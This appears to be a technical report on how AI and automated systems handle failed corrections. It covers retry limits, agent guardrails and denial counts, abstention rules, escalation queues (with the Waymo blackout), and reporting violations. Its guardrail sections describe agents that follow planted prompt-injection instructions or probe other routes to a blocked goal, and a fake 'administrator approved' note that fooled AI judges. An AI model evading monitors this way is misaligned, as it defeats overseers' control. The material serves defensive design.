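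The pass rate may not show that repair is making answers worse. Suppose 80 percent of answers are good, and the checker passes 90 percent of good answers and 7 percent of bad ones. It then passes about 73 percent of all answers. If repair reduces the share of good answers to 60 percent but makes the bad ones so plausible that half of them pass, the pass rate rises to 74 percent. To notice the drop in quality, an operator needs to check a sample of answers independently of the checker.

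### Does repair converge?

When a repair loop should stop depends heavily on the model and the task. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on writing tasks that a program could check exactly. The tasks set an exact word count, required certain words in certain places, or combined a required number of sentences with other limits. After each draft, the program listed every remaining error, and the model could revise up to eight times.

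Average success ranged from 17.4 percent for Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, to 99.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0 percent. Repair with exact feedback nearly always worked on these tasks for the strongest models. Among the others, size did not predict success well. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 76 percent, while Qwen3 32B, with four times as many parameters, averaged 56 percent.

When Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B both revised GLM-4 9B's drafts to an exact length, Llama succeeded 85 percent of the time and GLM only 8 percent, so the first drafts do not explain these gaps. One version of Qwen3 often left the word count unchanged even when the feedback stated exactly how many words to add or remove.

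Performance also levelled off at different times on different tasks. Several models were still improving on exact length near the eighth revision, while most gains on required words came in the early rounds. *A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building* (2026) found a similar split when models repaired software that would not build on a different type of processor. Some models kept gaining from new error logs, while others made most of their successful repairs in the first two rounds and few or none in the third.

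#### Going round in circles

In Jiang and colleagues' tests, 79 to 90 percent of failed runs, depending on the task, repeated an earlier draft exactly. About 50 to 70 percent ended with the same draft three times in a row. Others cycled through two, three or four drafts, for example cutting a sentence to meet the word limit and then restoring it to include a required word.

A repeated draft is a good reason to consider stopping. Among length tasks still unsolved after four revisions, the odds of success in the next four were about 5 percent as high for a run that had only repeated itself as for a run with no repeats. This estimate adjusts for how close the draft was and other differences. If a run with no repeats had an even chance of success, a run of nothing but repeats would have about a 4 percent chance. This doesn't prove that repetition causes failure, but a warning sign is enough for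 a stopping rule, and comparing two drafts takes almost no compute.

Clearing the conversation can stop a repair loop from repeating itself, but it raises final success much less. Jiang and colleagues took runs that had begun repeating themselves and removed the earlier drafts and feedback, keeping only the current draft and its errors. The share of runs whose next revision broke out of the repetition rose by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B, but final success rose by only 11 and 5 points, to 22 and 8 percent. On other tasks, clearing the history sometimes made repetition worse. One fresh start may be worth trying, but for models like these, the loop should probably end if the repetition returns.

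#### Reaching a stable answer

Some repair loops converge quickly. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), models translated written descriptions into SysMLv2, a formal language for describing engineered systems, and a program reported every breach of the language's rules. Across 604 cases, all the models approached full conformance within a few repair rounds, although their first attempts differed. A precise checker and error message make the task much easier for the model, but a translation can follow every rule of the language and still describe the wrong system.

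Text can also stop changing without any checker. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 repeatedly polishing abstracts of machine-learning papers. Most of the edits came in the first few rounds, after which the text barely changed. The paper suggests stopping when the number of edits becomes small. This saves money on polishing but would be a poor safety rule, because a false statement can remain unchanged through every round.

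### When another repair is worth trying

Repair can also damage a good answer. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, give a rule that accounts for this. Let b be the probability that the current answer is good, α the probability that a repair fixes a bad answer, and β the probability that it spoils a good one. (This β is not the checker's miss rate.) One more repair changes the probability of a good answer by

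(1 − b)α − bβ

The loop should therefore continue only while b is below α/(α + β). If repairs fix 30 percent of bad answers and spoil 10 percent of good ones, the threshold is 0.75. Another repair would then raise a 50 percent chance of a good answer to 60 percent, but lower a 90 percent chance to 84 percent.

The confidence threshold varies too much for one fixed level to work everywhere. Wu and colleagues measured it at 0.95 where repairs usually helped and 0.29 where they usually did harm.

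The researchers tested the rule mostly on small, older models, under conditions designed to make repair go wrong. In one test on school mathematics problems, 45 percent of answers were correct at first and 87 percent after two repairs. From the third round, they gave the model a mismatched prompt, and by the sixth round only 12 percent were correct. In a related test, five mandatory repairs reduced the share of correct answers from 70 to 12 percent.

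An ordinary loop is probably less dangerous than that last figure suggests, because the system kept rewriting answers even after the checker had approved them. A loop that stopped once most of the checker's votes were favourable ended with 69 percent correct, almost the same as making no repairs. Wu and colleagues' rule reached 72 percent with fewer than one repair on average, but its advantage over no repair could have been chance. The evidence for stopping early is much stronger than the evidence for this particular rule.

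The rule also requires estimates of α, β and the checker's error rates. With one checker that could barely distinguish good answers from bad, the estimates failed and only 22 percent of final answers were correct, compared with 80 percent without repair. In that case, a simpler rule got 79 percent correct by keeping the earlier answer unless the new one received at least five more favourable votes out of eight. Loops often return the latest version by default, so saving the best earlier one is an easy precaution.

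*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) applies similar reasoning to answers that a checker has flagged. A retry helps only if it repairs more wrong answers than it breaks correct ones. In a test with 1,319 questions, replacing every flagged answer gained 8 correct answers. Using extra evidence to choose between the old and new answers gained 15, which raised accuracy from 27.8 to 29.0 percent, but this increase was not statistically significant.

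### Where agent guardrails set the limit

When an agent's action fails a check, the agent can propose another, which creates a repair loop even if nobody designed one. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberately built loop. Before each tool call, three checks look for wrong arguments, skipped steps and unnecessary calls. If a check finds a fault, the agent receives an explanation and may revise its plan. After two failed retries, the guardrail permanently blocks the call and alerts a person, who receives the full history and all the feedback.

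Naik and colleagues tested this on 580 tasks with simulated tools, such as finding a customer's orders or booking a meeting. Without the guardrail, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 of them. With the guardrail, it completed 30 of those, and only 2 of the 429 tasks that had succeeded before were wrongly blocked. That is a useful gain for so few wrongful blocks, though four-fifths of the failures remained. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ran the checks and graded the results, so some of the gain may reflect errors that the checker and the grader share, although the grader agreed with human reviewers in 56 of 60 sampled cases. The test also used only one retry limit, so it can't show whether two retries are better than one or five.

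Claude Code counts blocks across different actions. According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, auto mode pauses if the classifier blocks 3 actions in a row or 20 in total. Claude Code then goes back to asking the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. In an unattended run where Claude Code can't ask anyone, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working.

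Codex ends the turn after 3 denials in a row, or 10 among the last 50 reviews in the same turn, according to OpenAI's documentation from May 2026. A user can then approve one specific denied action for a single retry, but the reviewer examines the retry and may refuse it again.

All of these counts use repeated blocks as evidence of a problem without identifying its cause, but stopping is sensible whether the classifier lacks information or the agent is following an attacker's instructions. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. A person can then explain that the unfamiliar server belongs to the company, and further attempts without that information would waste time. If the agent is following an attacker's instructions, further attempts are dangerous. At a miss rate of 7 percent, there is a 77 percent chance that at least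 one of 20 harmful proposals would get through.

Whether to let an unattended run continue is harder to judge. The agent may have plenty of harmless work left, such as reading files or running approved tests, that won't get done if the run ends. But if the agent keeps trying other ways to reach the blocked goal, the count doesn't limit its attempts. A safer compromise would be to let the run continue but refuse further actions of the blocked type. The guardrail would need to recognise the goal behind an action, because an agent that can't delete a folder with one command may try another.

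In long sessions, a limit on total denials works differently from a limit on denials within a recent window. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless actions. A session with 2,000 checked actions, all harmless, would have about 20 wrongful denials, enough to reach Claude Code's limit on the total. At the same rate, Codex's window of 50 reviews would contain an average of 0.5 wrongful denials, so it would almost never reach its limit of 10. But an agent that makes one forbidden request in every six would have only 8 or 9 denials in each window of 50, so under Codex's limit it could continue until the turn ended. Claude Code would pause it after about 120 checked actions.

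### Chow's rule and the choice to abstain

A retry limit ends the search, but a system may also do better to decline an answer that passed. C. K. Chow's work on pattern recognition, which Ray dates to 1970, gives the standard rule. Let p be the probability that the answer is wrong, E the cost of a wrong answer and R the cost of declining. Answering costs p × E on average, so the system should decline if

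p > R/E

The rule for declining has the same form as the rule for blocking an unchecked action. If a wrong answer costs $100 and declining costs $5, the system should answer only when the chance of error is 5 percent or less.

In the earlier example with 100 requests, 66 percent of the answers that passed on the third attempt were bad. Under Chow's rule, the loop should decline rather than return those answers, unless declining is at least two-thirds as bad as a mistake. A loop should therefore record how many attempts each answer needed, since passing on the third attempt can be much weaker evidence that an answer is good than passing on the first.

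Declining more often reduces errors but leaves more people without an answer. Researchers in selective classification, the study of systems that may decline to answer, call the share of cases answered "coverage". Suppose a model receives 1,000 questions. It is wrong on 1 percent of the 600 it is most confident about, 10 percent of the next 300 and 40 percent of the last 100.

| Questions answered | Coverage | Errors among answers |
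|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100% | 7.6% |
| The most confident 900 | 90% | 4.0% |
| The most confident 600 | 60% | 1.0% |

With the costs above, the model should answer 600 questions. If declining cost $20, because users had to wait a day for a specialist, it should answer 900. Declining lowers the error rate only if the model is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. If it is equally confident about everything, it can only choose which questions to decline at random, and declining 40 percent of them leaves the error rate at 7.6 percent.

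### Setting the threshold from past cases

Chow's rule needs a reliable probability, but a checker's score often isn't one. A score of 0.9 may not mean a 90 percent chance of harm. Conformal calibration avoids this problem by using past cases to choose a threshold, so the scores don't have to be probabilities.

For example, a developer might collect 99 past actions that people have confirmed were harmful, and want to miss no more than 5 percent of future ones. The method has three steps:

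1. Run the checker on all 99 actions and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
2. Take the fifth-lowest score as the threshold.
3. Block every future action that scores at or above it.

If the next harmful action comes from the same source as the past ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions below, between or above the 99 old scores. Only five of those positions are below the threshold, so the checker has at most a 5 percent chance of missing the action. This holds for any checker, however poor, but the 5 percent limit applies to the average over possible sets of past cases as well as future actions.

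#### How blocking everything earns a certificate

A poor checker meets this limit on missed harm by blocking many harmless actions. If it gives harmful and harmless actions similar scores, a threshold that catches 95 percent of the harmful actions will also block about 95 percent of the harmless ones. A guardrail that blocks every action satisfies any such limit, because it never misses a harmful one.

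Having too few harmful examples for calibration can force a system to block everything. With n such examples, the method requires 1/(n + 1) to be no larger than the permitted miss rate, so a 5 percent limit requires at least 19. Ray calibrated 23 AI judges on a set with 35 harmful instructions, using half at a time. That left only 17 or 18, so every judge had to block everything at the 5 percent limit. At 10 percent, one of the better judges, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1 percent of harmful instructions but blocked 78 percent of harmless ones.

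Long tasks need even more data. To keep the risk below 5 percent over ten actions, a simple approach allows 0.5 percent for each, which requires 199 harmful examples. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids dividing the limit, but the developer then needs records of whole tasks. A certificate should always come with the share of harmless actions that the guardrail blocks at the same threshold, because a guardrail that blocks everything would also meet the risk limit.

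#### When blocking changes what comes next

The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble past ones, and the guardrail can make this false. Ray gives an example with two agents that behave identically when nothing blocks them. After a block, one agent stops, and the other proposes a new harmful action. Recordings made without a guardrail look the same for both, so nobody can predict from them how much blocking each agent will need.

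Ray also ran a real agent with and without guardrails on tasks in which an attacker had planted instructions. In 949 runs without a guardrail, 45 attacks succeeded. A strict guardrail reduced this to 4, but it blocked 78 percent of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25 to 18 percent. A lighter guardrail blocked 12 percent of calls and hardly affected task completion, but 30 attacks still succeeded, a drop that could have been due to chance.

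Ray ran 389 tasks in matched pairs, with and without the lighter guardrail. The guardrail stopped 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but another 22 succeeded only when it was present. Ray takes these 22 as proof that blocking changed what the agent did next, though ordinary variation between runs may account for some of them. Testing the guardrail only on old recordings would have counted the 29 stopped attacks but missed the other 22. The remedy is to run the agent again with the guardrail on.

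Repair loops have the same weakness, because a threshold calibrated on first drafts may not hold for third drafts, which the model writes after reading two explanations of what the checker rejects. Attackers can break the assumption too. When Ray added a short note claiming that an administrator had already approved the request, 8 of 11 judges missed 20 to 60 percentage points more of the harmful instructions. A developer could calibrate on drafts from every round and on known attacks, but the guarantee would still not cover a new kind of attack.

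### What to send instead

A loop that gives up can refuse, send part of the answer or hand the task to a more limited model. (It can also pass the case to a person.)

Refusal is the simplest option to get right, because an empty answer contains no errors. It suits cases where any answer might do serious harm, such as a drug dose that has failed every check. But the user still has a problem to solve, so the system should say what it could not confirm and, if possible, what information would help. For example, "I can't confirm your eligibility without your start date" is much more useful than "I can't help with that."

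A partial answer preserves whatever passed. Guardrails AI's filter option does this for structured data by dropping the failing field and returning the rest. This is probably better than refusing when a travel plan has one unverified restaurant. It could be dangerous in a medical record, where a doctor may read a missing allergy entry as "no allergies", so the system should mark what it removed. One of Naik and colleagues' test cases sets a good standard. A tool returns only three of a customer's five orders, and the agent must report those three, say that two are missing and invent nothing.

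Partial answers also work badly when the parts depend on one another. For example, a user who gets only three correct steps of a five-step boiler repair may be left with a dismantled boiler.

Handing over to a more restricted model keeps the service going with less power to do harm. For example, if a shop's main agent can issue refunds, the shop could respond to three blocked attempts by passing the customer to a model that can only look up orders and explain the refund policy. This resembles the Simplex architecture for machines, in which a simple controller takes over from a complex one. However, engineers can verify the simple controller, whereas a smaller language model may be less accurate than the one it replaces.

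Removing tools and permissions provides the safety, so a developer could get much of the benefit by keeping the same model and removing its ability to issue refunds. The replacement's answers still need checking. The replacement should receive the customer's original request without the failed drafts, because a planted instruction that misled the first model could mislead the second. If the task requires the missing permission, as issuing a refund does, the limited model should report this immediately and not start another loop.

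## When should a case go to a person, and can that person handle it?

If a system can't correct an action and declining it isn't acceptable either, it can pass the case to a person. This helps only if the person answers in time and decides better than the system would have alone. People who approve an agent's commands all day tend to stop reading them, and a support team that normally replies within seconds can fall far behind when many machines need help at once.

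### What escalation needs

Suppose a bank's fraud check can't decide about a $5,000 transfer at 4 pm, and the money leaves at 5 pm. An analyst can settle the case if four conditions hold:

- **Time.** If the analyst needs 10 minutes to investigate and 1 minute to stop the transfer, someone has to pick up the case by 4:49.
- **Information.** The analyst needs the customer's past payments and the reason the check failed. A message that reads "Transfer flagged. Approve?" invites a guess.
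- **Authority.** The analyst can stop the transfer without first finding a manager.
- **A free person.** An analyst with 40 cases ahead of this one will not reach it by 4:49.

If W is the wait for a free person, R the time to review the case, A the time to act and D the time before the harm, escalation can work only if

W + R + A < D

The bank also needs a rule for what to do with the transfer while it waits for a person to answer. Holding the transfer is sensible because it can go out the next day. If nobody has answered by 5 pm, the bank could hold it overnight and tell the customer why. The bank should not treat a missing answer as approval, just as it should not treat a classifier's timeout as approval.

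Asking a person is most useful when blocking a request and allowing it would both be expensive. Suppose the earlier unchecked request would still do $20 of damage on average, but blocking it would waste $50 of work. Asking takes $1 of somebody's time. If that person catches 90 percent of harmful actions, the remaining risk costs $2, so asking costs $3 in total instead of the $20 from allowing the request, ignoring any harmless actions the person refuses. The saving depends almost entirely on the share of harmful actions the person catches.

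### How well people review an agent's commands

Without auto mode, Claude Code normally asks the user to approve commands before it runs them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that tested how well 1,053 paid professional testers review these commands. Partway through each tester's coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved the prompt.

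Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused to approve the commands. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed, so adding their review to the classifier's would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. In the example above, asking costs about $18 if the reviewer catches 13.6 percent of harmful actions. If the reviewer catches only 5 percent, asking costs $20, the same as not asking.

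Anthropic was evaluating its own product and used the results to justify making it the default. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own code, so they had little to lose from a bad command. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The comparison also leaves out harmless commands, so it can't show how many of those either side would wrongly refuse.

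An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, fills part of that gap. In 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. But it missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted. Anthropic warned that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. The 13.6 percent is probably a fair measure of people clicking through routine prompts, but not of an engineer studying one change to a payment system.

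Anthropic's safety systems flagged some real sessions in which people were working on their own projects. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, though, and may have chosen different modes for different kinds of work.

#### Fewer, larger questions

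Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, but they reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless, and users evidently read some of what the agent shows them. A plan also arrives before the work starts, when it is easy to change.

This suggests asking the user to approve one plan instead of answering 50 small questions. The evidence is indirect, because users may reject a plan for its design rather than its danger, and the experiment hid its dangerous commands in ordinary prompts, not in plans. A plan also can't list everything the agent will try. If an approved plan includes "clean up old files", the guardrail should still check the command that deletes them.

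Asking people for approval too often can also lead them to turn off the check. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users had either used a mode that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often than manual approval does. In their illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of these and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and asked the user about the other 3.

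Under manual approval, the user would have seen those 7 actions among 720 prompts, about one in every hundred. With the reviewer, the user sees 3 questions, all about actions that another checker has already refused. But the user never sees an action that the reviewer wrongly approves. In OpenAI's synthetic tests, the reviewer denied 90.3 percent of actions that went too far and 99.3 percent of those caused by planted instructions. Trębacz and colleagues also found cases in which an attacker could mislead the reviewer, and they advise against treating it as a guarantee.

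### When every machine needs help at once

Even an excellent reviewer can't help a case while it waits in a long queue. Suppose a company runs 1,000 delivery robots, and its reviewers can handle 300 cases an hour. Each robot needs help about once every five hours, so about 200 cases normally arrive each hour and the reviewers have time to spare.

Then a storm makes each robot request help every 100 minutes, and arrivals rise to 600 an hour. The queue grows by 300 cases an hour. After two hours 600 cases are waiting, and a new one waits two hours for an answer. In general, with a arrivals and c completed cases an hour, a case that arrives t hours into the event waits

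W = (a − c)t / c

Here W equals t, so the wait grows by one minute for every minute of the storm. If a waiting robot can safely block a doorway for at most two minutes, the team is too slow two minutes into the storm. If the storm stops after two hours and arrivals return to 200 an hour, the reviewers reduce the backlog by only 100 cases an hour and need another six hours to clear it.

A manager would not have predicted this from ordinary days, because a storm affects every robot at once. If the robots' problems were unrelated, the number of cases per hour would vary around 200 with a standard deviation of about 14 (the square root of 200). The chance of more than 300 cases in an hour would then be below one in a billion, so a team that could handle 300 would look generously staffed.

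The same cause can also slow the reviewers down. If the storm makes each case take twice as long, they can handle only 150 an hour, and a case that arrives two hours in waits six hours instead of two.

### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

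A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a request to the company's remote assistance staff to confirm that it may proceed. These agents give advice and do not drive the car. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that the cars wait until an agent deals with the request, which usually happens promptly.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) traces this rule to the company's early deployment, when it introduced confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution". The rule had worked in smaller outages, but on 20 December the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and the requests came in what Waymo called a "concentrated spike".

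The first lights failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and replies slowed, leaving some cars stopped at dark intersections. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and hurried to park its cars or recall them to depots.

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company at first declined to give a number, citing trade secrets. The total overstates the effect of the confirmation rule because it includes stops caused by heavy traffic and other drivers. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 percent of the stops. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to the San Francisco County Transportation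 Authority.

#### The second queue

City staff who needed a car moved had to call Waymo's hotline for emergency services, which was overloaded too. The city's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline between roughly 3 and 8 pm and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

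At 5:14 pm an ambulance set out for an address near 7th Street, and a disabled Waymo car blocked it on the way. Staff called the hotline at 5:28, and at 5:55 they were still asking when a Waymo team would arrive. The ambulance was 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and one city bus or tram was delayed by 41 minutes.

The ambulance crew could see the car in front of them, so they had the information they needed, but they lacked the authority to move it. The fire department's usual procedure is to try hand signals, then contact the company through the car's outside speaker. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release control to the firefighters. In December, this procedure made a crew with only seconds to act depend on a company office where no one was available.

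Most of the city's reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. This is consistent with a backlog that takes time to clear, but people may also have reported cars that had already been stopped for a while. The city says its records can't separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. It identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday, and believes it missed many.

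#### Why the usual staffing was not enough

Waymo sets staffing using records of requests by city and time of day, along with projected trips and mileage, according to its letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. This is reasonable when the cars' problems are unrelated to one another. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports the resulting staffing as about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

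Nobody outside Waymo can calculate how far requests exceeded capacity, because the company doesn't publish how often its cars request help. None of the seven driverless-vehicle companies that Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned would disclose this, according to the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Waymo's own facilities were also losing power, so it had begun recalling cars at about 3 pm. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that cellular networks failed as well. Waymo's cars are designed to find a safe place to pull over if they lose a stable connection to an agent. But by Waymo's account, a car with a good connection and no answer stayed where it was, and this was unsafe at a busy intersection.

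### What changed in 2026

By the end of January, Waymo had added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. The company could also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. At a city hearing in March, Waymo apologised and described more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most important problems first.

California tightened its rules for driverless cars in April. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists requirements for companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and to direct cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. Companies must also report when their vehicles become immobilised. Some of these rules take effect in stages. The 30-second rule directly addresses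 the calls on hold, but answering quickly helps a blocked ambulance only if the person who answers can move the car.

San Francisco had asked the utilities regulator for more, including mandatory emergency plans scaled to fleet size and joint exercises to test them. In May, the regulator's staff asked Waymo how it would protect riders and the public in a major disruption. Waymo described its procedures, and in August the staff approved its expansion to more of California (California Public Utilities Commission, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, but the staff ruled this outside the scope of the review because the DMV is responsible for road safety. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposed decision in the regulator's wider rulemaking, covers permits, exemptions and airports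 but not emergency planning.

According to the California Legislature's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), the May version of a state bill, SB 1246, would have required one remote assistant for every five cars at all times. For 3,000 cars, that means 600 people on duty instead of 70. If every car sent a request at the same moment and each request took 30 seconds, the last car would get its answer after more than 21 minutes with 70 assistants (about one for every 43 cars), and after two and a half minutes with 600. The legislature later sent a version of the bill to the governor, according to the Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*.

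More staff would shorten the wait, but some answers would still be wrong. The NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information.

Other shared causes have stopped Waymo's cars. Over the Fourth of July holiday, cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, flooded streets stopped several cars during a storm, and Waymo paused its service in the city (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Marking a region as blacked out or replying to cars faster wouldn't solve these problems. Also in November, Waymo recalled its cars over problems that included intersections where a person directs traffic, as police did during the power cut (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

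### Comparing the remedies

A company could hire enough reviewers to handle its worst day, which in the delivery robot example means 600 cases an hour. On a normal day, those reviewers would have nothing to do two-thirds of the time, so most companies will look for a cheaper option.

**Limiting escalation** keeps the queue from growing. The robot company could send people only the 300 riskiest cases each hour and give the other 300 a default response. Waymo's blackout marking is somewhat similar, since the cars settle more cases themselves. Limiting escalation leads to worse decisions in cases where the doubt was justified.

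Sorting the queue by urgency is a milder measure, but it solves less of the problem. If 60 of the 600 hourly cases are urgent, reviewers who take those first can answer them almost at once. They then have time for only 240 of the other 540, so the queue still grows by 300 an hour.

**Grouping cases** works well when one cause produces the same question many times. If 600 requests concern 40 dark intersections, a person could make 40 decisions instead of 600 by looking at each intersection once and sending the answer to every vehicle there. But a mistake would then affect 15 vehicles on average. An answer can also become wrong as soon as a police officer steps into the road, so it needs to expire quickly.

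**A stronger automatic reviewer** doesn't tire, and operators can add computing capacity faster than trained staff. If it settled 70 percent of the 600 cases an hour, only 180 would reach people, fewer than on an ordinary day. Anthropic's and OpenAI's results are good evidence for using one on an agent's shell commands, with people handling what it refuses. It would help less with robots in a storm, because the cases that reach people are already the ones the software couldn't settle. The reviewer may also depend on the network that the storm has knocked out.

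**A safe action that needs no reply** is the most dependable remedy, because it works however long the queue is. Motional, another driverless-car company, told Senator Markey that in an ambiguous situation its cars stop safely before requesting help. If nobody can resolve the problem remotely, the car stays stopped and the company may send someone.

A software agent can often continue with other work and save its questions for the user to answer together in the morning. A car needs a safe place to wait, so it should request confirmation before it reaches an intersection and pull over to the kerb if no answer comes within, say, 30 seconds.

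Vehicles may not be able to reach a free kerb in a traffic jam, so the fleet has to start parking while traffic is still moving. In San Francisco, about 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service. With the robot company's numbers, a new case would by then have been waiting 55 minutes for an answer. Alerting a manager uses up some of that time, but a rule that parks the vehicles automatically once the expected wait passes a limit can act within the first few minutes.

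## What should be reported when a violation remains or a check did not run?

A report should give the size of any violation that remains, or state that the size is unknown because the check did not run. Most responses to a failed correction depend on good reports. A fleet can park itself when help is slow only if it has an accurate count of the vehicles that are waiting. An operator can't choose sensibly between blocking unchecked actions and letting them through without knowing how often they turn out to be harmful.

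### Measuring a violation

For a single constraint, the residual violation is

r = max(0, g(u))

The reported residual is zero for an acceptable action and otherwise equals the amount by which the action breaks the rule. An optimizer with a slack variable already calculates it. The residual is easiest to interpret in physical units. If a nurse steps out half a metre ahead of a hospital cart that needs 2 metres to stop, the residual is 1.5 metres.

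When there are several constraints, the report should list each residual in its own units. Suppose a robot arm comes 4 centimetres too close to a person and moves 0.1 metres per second too fast. Adding those numbers would be meaningless, but they can be compared after dividing each by an amount that would be serious. If those amounts are 5 centimetres and 0.5 metres per second, the scaled values are 0.8 for distance and 0.2 for speed, so the worst is distance. *LUMINA* (2026), a benchmark for neural networks that predict how to run a power grid, similarly gives separate figures for power imbalances and overloaded lines, plus a total adjusted for the size of the grid.

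Averages can make a serious violation look negligible. If a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person, and it does so in 99 of 100 steps but touches the person in the other, the average violation is only 5 millimetres.

Gaps of this size occur in real systems. Some neural networks end in a correction layer, which repeatedly moves the network's answer towards one that satisfies the constraints. *Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural Networks via Adaptive Screening* (Goertzen, Bae and Azizan, 2026) reports tests of such networks on a power grid with 118 connection points. For one version, the average violation of the inequality constraints was 0.00014 and the largest was 0.026, nearly 190 times as much.

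When the correction stopped too early, after only 100 rounds with all the constraints included, the network's plans cost 2.94 percent less on average than a standard solver's and were cheaper in all 200 test cases. They were cheaper because they broke the constraints, so the network would have ranked first in a report that listed only costs.

*Pinet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) sets such apparent savings to zero when comparing methods. This alone would make a plan that violates constraints look perfect, but the paper also plots the worst violation for every test problem. It calls its correction layer "feasible-by-design" in the sense that the output approaches a feasible one as the number of iterations grows. After finitely many iterations, the equality constraints hold but the inequalities may not, so the measured residual still needs to be reported.

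The average of the worst tenth of runs is also useful. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) measured it for simulated robots that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. Each run had a limit of 25 penalty points. Robots trained with one standard method averaged 19 points, within the limit, but averaged 139 in their worst tenth of runs. None of the five methods compared kept the worst tenth within the limit.

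This figure can still understate a very rare violation. In the example with 100 steps, nine of the worst ten have no violation, so their average is 0.05 metres. The report should therefore also give the maximum and the number of trials, because a rare failure is more likely to appear in more trials. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each method's largest violation in 10,000 test runs and the share of runs with no violation. The largest violation observed may still not be the worst possible. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) reports that several studies searched for the worst case of a learned optimizer and found it to be orders of magnitude worse than the average.

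### Predicted and measured violations

A solver calculates the residual of the command it sends, but safety depends on where the machine actually goes. Liu and colleagues logged both the commanded and measured positions of their switch-operating robot, whose tool had to stay at least 50 millimetres from the neighbouring switch. The commanded gap never fell below 50.00 millimetres, so the solver's figures alone would have shown no violations. The joint sensors recorded 20 samples below the limit, with a minimum of 49.04 millimetres, probably because the arm lags slightly behind its commands.

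The tool crossed the limit by less than a millimetre, which is well within a 5-centimetre margin. But the commanded and measured gaps can differ by much more than that. On two occasions, the commanded gap was still about 61 millimetres when the measured gap reached 50 millimetres.

The measured gap can also be wrong. The robot estimates the switch's position from camera images before the trial, so a one-centimetre error in that estimate would affect both figures equally. Autenrieb and colleagues similarly warn that their "verified feasible" result applies only to the numbers stored in the program and does not cover errors in the sensors, the actuators or the model of the machine. A report should therefore state whether each residual comes from the solver, sensors or a later inspection.

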